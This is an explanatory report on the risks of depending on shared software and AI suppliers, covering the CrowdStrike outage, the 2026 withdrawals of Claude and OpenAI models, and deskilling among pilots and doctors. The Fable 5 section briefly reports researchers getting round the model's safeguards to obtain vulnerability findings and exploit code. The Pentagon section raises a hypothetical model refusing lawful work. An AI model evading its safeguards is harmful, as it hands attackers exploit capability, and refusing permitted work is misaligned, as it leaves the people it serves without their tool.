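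Organisations that used different software avoided the outage. The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and China's major airlines, which did not use CrowdStrike, flew close to their normal schedules, according to OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024). Software companies mostly run their cloud services on Linux. Of the more than 6,000 such companies that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported interruptions that day, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier cloud failures had affected more than 1,000.

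This variety kept the outage from spreading further, but it did little to protect a hospital whose computers all ran Windows and Falcon. Such a hospital would have needed some machines with a different operating system or security program, and staff who could do the essential work on them.

### Who recovered quickly

Most of the hospital disruptions that Tully and colleagues timed with address scans ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers generally took longer to recover than those using cloud systems, probably partly because technicians can repair cloud servers remotely but have to visit physical computers, such as those at check-in desks, in person.

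By 24 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to more than 97% of its level a week earlier, and by 29 July to about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use on 24 July was lower.

Repairing the computers did not immediately restore the services. By the end of the weekend, United and American were flying almost normally, but Delta was still cancelling about 1,500 flights a day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, compared with nearly 1,500 at United (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*). Analysts at Bernstein mainly blamed Delta's heavy reliance on its Atlanta hub, which left many stranded passengers in one place. Its planes also had more seats on average, and its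 mix of aircraft types made it harder to move people between flights.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's technology, and claimed that rivals relied on their products more but recovered faster. The analysts did not find that Delta had underinvested. Its capital spending on things other than aircraft, such as computer systems, was about 2.25% of its 2023 revenue, slightly above the industry average of 2%. But spending doesn't show how well an airline has prepared to restart, so both explanations could be partly right.

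### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps in many countries. Two automated processes interfered with each other while updating the region's naming system, which tells programs where to find each service on the network, and erased the address of a widely used database. The database still existed, but programs could not find it until engineers restored the address by hand. Other Amazon services that relied on it took many more hours to recover.

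The Amazon outage spread mainly from one service to others, whereas the CrowdStrike file crashed each machine directly. Amazon's customers also did not have to repair crashed machines themselves. But in both cases automation carried a small error into a component that many organisations shared, and could not undo it. The Minor Planet Center moved to Amazon's cloud three weeks after the Amazon outage, which exposed asteroid warning to failures of this kind.

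### When the shared component is an AI model

An AI supplier that runs a model on its own servers can also change it for every user at once. If the new version stopped working, users would notice, and the supplier could restore the old one without anyone having to fix users' computers in person. In this respect, a faulty AI update would be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike file.

A faulty model, however, may keep giving wrong answers without any obvious sign of failure. Suppose a bank uses a model to read loan applications, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 3%. No computer would crash, and someone would have to check about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual statistical threshold. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a day and discovers the problem after three weeks, the supplier can restore the old model in minutes,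 but the bank must review 21,000 decisions.

### Staged release and fixed versions

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made Falcon check the length of its list before reading from it, and began testing every new rule before release. It also began releasing rule files in stages, sending each new file to a small group of machines first and watching for problems before sending it to larger groups. Customers can choose when and where to install these files.

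If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, assuming it noticed the fault as quickly as it did. But delaying updates this way leaves the other machines unprotected against new attacks for longer. Letting customers choose when to install updates also has a drawback, because if they all wait for somebody else to go first, nobody finds the fault.

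Microsoft has tried to limit the damage a bad update can do. In July 2024 it recommended that security programs keep only a small part in the kernel and read update files outside the kernel, where a failed program can restart. In September Microsoft planned to make more security features available outside the kernel, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024). CRN reported that a year after the outage, Microsoft was still working with rival security companies on safer deployment. CrowdStrike supports the change but said in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without kernel software.

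Staged release would protect users of AI less well, because it works only if someone notices a fault before the next stage begins. People notice within minutes when an update crashes their computers, but an update that makes a model slightly worse at reading loan applications could pass through every stage unnoticed.

Fixed versions give users more time to check a new model before switching to it. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one, and both announce retirement dates in advance. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A bank can use this time to compare the old and new versions on past applications. People using an ordinary chatbot usually have less control over when the model changes.

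Even when a customer stays on a fixed version of a model, the supplier may still be able to change the parts around it, such as a safety filter or a search tool. CrowdStrike's rule files similarly reached customers who had chosen an older version of Falcon. The fixed model also runs on the supplier's servers, so fixing the version offers no protection if those servers fail or if the supplier or a government cuts off access.

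## Frontier models withdrawn from users in 2026

In 2026, users lost or nearly lost working AI models in three disputes. The US Department of Defense began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, Anthropic switched off its newest models for everyone after a government order, and OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool.

None of these models ran a global function. Programmers and security staff used them to write code and find flaws in software, and the Defense Department had built Claude into some of its workflows. People set the tasks, and conventional software passed requests to the models.

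### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which operations it could carry out. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the two sides failed to agree, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically applied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

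The department was partly worried about dependence. Suppose an intelligence unit uses Claude to sort intercepted messages, and Anthropic decides that this counts as mass surveillance. If Claude then refuses the work, the unit loses its tool, even if the work is legal.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction |
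| 27 August | The same court | Lin rules for Anthropic on four of five claims and permanently blocks the designation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | The judges vote 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different rule |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after installation, but she found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a risk.

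The appeals court judged the other designation by "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the department could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

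The courts are closer on the practical question than they look, because Lin also accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. A military that can't accept a supplier's limits has a good reason to switch, but a much weaker reason to tell contractors to end all their other business with that supplier.

After the September ruling, the department could continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it for department work. The ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the company was considering a further appeal. The removal was still under way seven months after the February order. The court cases may have slowed it, but the delay suggests that even a very rich customer can't replace a model quickly.

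### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks.

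| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government restricts them at 17:21 Eastern time, and Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department issued the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did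 not cover.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests of the report, in which three less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but dozens of security experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic,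 Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

On 12 June nobody could be sure that the method would work only on minor flaws. A short suspension while experts checked this would have been easier to defend than one lasting 18 days.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that when the model returned, it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, although the order had been about them.

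Users could still turn to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or to rival suppliers. One customer, Legion, sued the US government. Legion, a US company that makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion could have used Fable 5 for three days at most, so its programmers were unlikely to have lost the ability to work without it. The company complained that it would fall behind in a fast-moving market, which is hard to assess because its competitors had lost Fable 5 too.

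### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. It became popular partly because developers could choose between models from different suppliers. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

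Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI sells a competing product, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a means of competition. OpenAI's commercial interest and its stated concern both favoured the withdrawal, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

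According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), developers could pick another supplier's model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's Codex extension, or pay OpenAI directly and enter a personal access key. The key would work for chat and some agent tasks, but not for autocomplete, automations or background agents.

The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access past 12 November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The new agreement has stronger rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. It also gives Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to OpenAI's newer models, including Astra, which OpenAI had said it would withhold. The long notice gave the companies time to negotiate, which Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

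### Notice, substitutes and work

In an ordinary retirement, by comparison, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

| Withdrawal | Notice | Substitutes | Work needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Defense Department | Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation; removal took months | Other suppliers' models | Remove Claude from the department's workflows and from contractors' work for it |
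| Fable 5 | None for users | Older Claude models, rival suppliers | Find every program that used Fable 5, redirect it and check the result |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | 76 days, later extended | Other models in Cursor, or OpenAI directly | Little for chat, more for background agents and automations |
| GPT-5 | Six months | Newer OpenAI models | Change the model's name in the code, adjust settings and test again |

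The customers with the least time had some of the most work to do. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have built much on it. If the order had come a year after launch, it would have caused much more trouble.

### Why switching takes work

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to look beyond staff who log in directly. Sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents may also send requests to the model, sometimes under another name or through another company's service.

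The instructions may not suit the new model either. People usually adjust instructions until a particular model gives the answers they want. For example, an insurer might tell a model to answer "yes" or "no" and have a conventional program read the answer. If the new model writes "Yes, because the policy covers floods", the program may reject the answer even though it is right.

Some of OpenAI's replacements for GPT-5 do not accept one of its settings, and one can use outside tools only through a different interface. Customers who trained their own version of a model lose that version on the day the model is retired.

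Replacements may also cost more. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. If a company sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets back 100 million, it pays $450. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost $1,500 for the same amount of text. A cheaper alternative would cost $150, but the company would have to test both models to find out whether the cheaper one is good enough.

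A new model can be better on average and still cause trouble. Suppose an office has 400 test cases, of which the old model gets 380 right and the new one 384. The new model corrects 16 of the old mistakes but makes 12 that the old one didn't:

380 + 16 − 12 = 384

Three-quarters of its 16 mistakes are new, so staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong will look for mistakes in the wrong places. Customers can face this problem without changing anything themselves, because some suppliers switch the model for them. From 1 December 2026, Google automatically sent requests for two older models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This kept customers' programs running, but the answers could change.

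Approvals may take longer than any of the technical work. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their policies, promises to customers, limits on data handling and industry rules before redirecting work to another model. An organisation can do most of this in advance by approving a second model and running its tests on both every few months.

### How much users rely on one supplier

Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had a reason to make the loss look small, and an average can hide how heavily some developers relied on those models. If one developer in 20 used only OpenAI's models, those developers would have to switch models for all their work in Cursor, while the rest would be unaffected.

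Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This presumably counts everyone who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. Neither figure measures how many organisations would have been unable to do their work.

The number of contracts a company holds can overstate how many independent suppliers it has, too. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that bought it from two of them would have lost access through both at once.

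A second developer's model protects better against a withdrawal, though it may share many of the first model's errors, as it does in finance. But both developers may be subject to the same government. In late June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request. An organisation that used both companies' models could have been without the newest model from either, though it would still have had their older ones.

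Users could avoid losing access to a model by keeping a copy of an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No supplier can switch off downloaded copies, but nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### When withdrawal is a safety measure

A government or supplier that finds a serious danger in a model needs to be able to stop it quickly. Every day of notice gives attackers another day to use it, but without notice the people who depend on it have no time to prepare. The total cost of a withdrawal with n days' notice is

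C = dn + S

where d is the expected damage for each day the model stays available, and S is the disruption to users when it goes. Suppose S is $100 million without notice, $50 million with a week's notice and $10 million with 60 days':

| Expected damage per day | No notice | One week | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $100 million | $50.7 million | $16 million |
| $1 million | $100 million | $57 million | $70 million |
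| $20 million | $100 million | $190 million | $1,210 million |

These figures are invented, but they show why one fixed notice period can't suit every case, since sixty days is best for the smallest danger but disastrous for the largest.

The danger is hard to estimate while people still disagree about it. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating methods of getting round a model's safeguards. It would score each method on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June method would have scored low on the first two. Because the supplier loses money if a method scores high, a government would need its own experts to check the score.

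Preparation by users also makes it easier for a government to act quickly. If all users had rehearsed a switch and this cut the disruption to a fifth, withdrawing a model without notice in the middle row would cost $20 million, compared with $17 million after waiting a week. Acting at once would then cost only $3 million more than waiting, instead of $43 million, so a government that was unsure about the danger could more easily justify withdrawing the model as a precaution.

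A supplier can also disable part of what a model does. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. If this had been possible for the disputed requests on 12 June, most people could have kept using the model for other work. Training the new classifier took time, though, so a supplier would need a cruder block ready for the first few days, such as sending every request about software security to the older model. Blocking certain requests wouldn't help if the danger came from the model's general abilities.

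Holding a model back before release does less harm than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 delayed access for most customers, but they had no existing work with the model to interrupt. It also left the government to decide who got the model first. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a clear and fair process.

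When a dispute is about contracts or trust rather than an imminent attack, there is little reason to withdraw a model without notice. Two or three months' notice would let users test a replacement and give the two sides time to settle, as OpenAI and SpaceX did.

A dangerous model may still be useful in an emergency. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again five days before the public got Fable 5 back, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Giving vetted users a powerful model may be less risky than giving the public a restricted one. The same approach could let power grids and hospitals keep a withdrawn model for a few weeks, with close monitoring, while they switched to an alternative. The supplier would have to verify these users in advance. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers it could still serve.

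Such a list would be harder to draw up for a global function. The European weather centre serves 35 countries, and an order like the one in June would bar nearly all of its staff from using an American model because of their nationality. Unless governments had agreed on an exemption beforehand, the centre would have to rely on a fallback that is not subject to US export controls.

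## Whether people can still take over: aviation and medicine

Trained people are a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. They can take over from an automated system only if they still have the skill, notice that the system has failed, and have enough time to act. Much of the evidence on this comes from aviation and medicine. On a long airline flight, conventional software does most of the flying, while pilots supervise it and deal with problems. In a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, AI can mark possible growths on a screen, but a doctor moves the camera and decides what to remove.

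### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more important its human operators may become. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operators then get the hardest cases but lose the routine work that used to prepare them.

Many of her examples come from industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An expert who has only watched an automatic controller for years may have become a beginner again. People also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

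People who take over from an automated system need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without this preparation.

Watching for a rare failure is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. An alarm is more reliable, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. In Ohio in 2003, it took people about an hour and a half to notice that an alarm had failed.

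The operators of early automated plants had often run the same plants by hand. Bainbridge worried that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. The long-run enfeeblement of society might begin this way in a single workplace.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system worked as designed. It rejected the unreliable readings, switched off the autopilot and automatic throttle, and changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The captain was resting, so the two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

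| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft starts to roll right, and one copilot takes the controls |
| About 10 seconds | He has raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft is climbing fast |
| Less than 1 minute | The aircraft leaves the range of conditions in which it can fly safely |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board |

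On Air France Flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, according to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. Neither copilot called for the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

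The crew's most serious mistake was failing to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose, but the copilot kept pulling it up. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) lists the crew's failure to diagnose the stall among the causes.

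The investigators attributed the copilot's excessive first movements to surprise and emotional shock. He may also have been following the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer. It may have wrongly shown that he should raise the nose, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The flight recorder did not store what the display showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it.

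The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so this was not a silent failure. But they had less than a minute to prevent the stall, and they had not practised what they needed to do.

### Which flying skills last

Some skills survive years of automation much better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it. The researchers also asked them to navigate without the flight computer and introduced three instrument failures without telling them.

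The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft, although only two of the 16 practised with the automation off at least sometimes. During arrivals, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot. They flew all the approaches by hand, and having the flight director made no significant difference. But partial automation made it harder to abandon a landing and climb away. The pilots missed 38% of their speed targets when following the flight director by hand, compared with 6% without it.

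Navigation was much worse. Only one pilot completed the route without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next, tasks the flight computer normally did for them.

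During the instrument failures, the researchers turned off the automatic warnings:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter responds too slowly | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Compass heading is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

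The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Almost all the pilots worked out the cause, but often slowly. Half triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five increased engine power.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots may lose these skills because they stop following what the automation is doing, though a correlation among 16 people can't prove it.

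The study had no comparison group of pilots who had never relied on automation, so it can't measure how much skill these pilots had lost. The simulated copilot also gave no advice, whereas a real one could have caught some errors. But an earlier experiment, published in 1971, supports the main finding. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly.

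Taking over a global function would depend mostly on diagnosis and judgment, which fade faster than the manual skill of holding an aircraft steady. For example, a grid operator has to work out which lines are down, and a forecaster has to judge which model is wrong.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

AI may also affect doctors' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each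 centre while doctors got used to the system.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience.

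The fall means that doctors working without AI found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100 than before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are less common, so the study could easily have missed a small change.

### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

In the study, detection fell after the centres introduced AI, but something else could have changed at the same time. The study had no similar clinics without AI for comparison. If detection at such clinics had also fallen over those months, from 28% to 25%, AI could explain at most about half of the six-point drop.

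One possible cause is workload, since tired or hurried doctors may find less. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left room for other patients. The researchers didn't know how long doctors had spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so they couldn't use that time to check whether doctors were rushing.

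The patients were also different, though age alone probably can't explain the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. A drop of 10 percentage points in the share of older patients would therefore lower the detection rate by about 2 points without any change in skill. That share would have to drop by almost 29 points to account for the whole fall, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The fall in detection also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

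Chance could also explain part of the fall. A centre with an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three, and the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall.

The Polish detection rate with AI is another reason for caution. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of 44 randomised trials, found that AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. In Poland, detection with AI was lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only lost the ability to work without help, AI should have made up for more of the loss. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

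Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the gains from AI, because the doctors in them may have got used to AI and become worse without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. The result would be the same for a patient during an AI outage, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

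van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer have to search every frame for growths may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. This is harmless, they argue, as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

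### Later studies of doctors

Other studies have not confirmed the loss of skill. In Japan, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. When working without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

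This study wasn't randomised either. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group argues that the patients probably differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and AI mainly helps with small growths. That is plausible, but such differences could also have affected the reassuring result on skill.

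*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* (2026), a review of cancer detection, cites a prospective trial that found AI made doctors neither better nor worse. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

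Meanwhile, the case for using AI has become stronger. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill level. A hospital would therefore need strong evidence of lost skill to justify giving up the AI. So far, the evidence supports monitoring how well doctors perform without AI more than it supports removing the AI.

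### Over-trust in automated advice

A person who still has a skill may not use it when a machine has already offered an answer. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors found fewer cancers when they expected AI to help them. In another experiment, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the growths, possibly because they were waiting for the marks instead of searching the whole picture.

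Telling people to trust machines less doesn't solve the problem. On Air France 447, the copilot may have followed a flight director that was wrong. In the simulator altimeter test, the flight director was right, but 12 of the 16 pilots ignored it and followed the faulty altimeter. Always obeying the flight director would have worked in the test but not on Air France 447. All five pilots in the test who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude.

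People may also have personal reasons to agree with a machine. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a doctor who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Accepting the AI's advice may therefore feel safer. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking doctors to record their own finding before they see the AI's. This would take more time, but doctors would have to examine the whole image themselves, which is the skill the hospital wants to preserve.

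### Practice and drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This practice has to include the skills that people forget. Eleven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay in practice, but most left the flight director on, so they still weren't deciding how to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp. None of the 16 practised navigating without the flight computer.

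For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of performance with and without it. The records would at least show whether there is a problem. But none of the colonoscopy studies above tested whether such practice restores a lost skill. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that there was no established solution.

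Practising without AI on patients also means that doctors miss more adenomas. Suppose a clinic turns off the AI for 100 of every 1,000 examinations. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the 44 trials, doctors will find adenomas in eight fewer patients. Even if the practice completely prevented a six-point loss of skill like the one reported in Poland, it would make up for those eight only if the AI were down for about 133 of the other 900 examinations, far more than one would expect from a reliable system. This estimate leaves out growths that the AI misses and an alert doctor could catch. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of the missed detections.

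Simulators serve the same purpose for pilots and plant operators. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions takes a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain skills such as navigation. Soldiers, too, must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real, according to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills.

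Repeating the same exercise may achieve little. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others in the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended simulating faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't, and teaching general ways to find a cause instead of one response to each fault.

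This is the main argument for unannounced drills. A weather office could give a forecaster an old case with one corrupted model and time how long it takes to spot the fault. A grid company's yearly restart training could include a black-start plant that unexpectedly fails. The comparison of the seven pilots with the rest suggests that routine practice isn't enough, but seven is a small number, and the comparison doesn't show that surprise drills work better.

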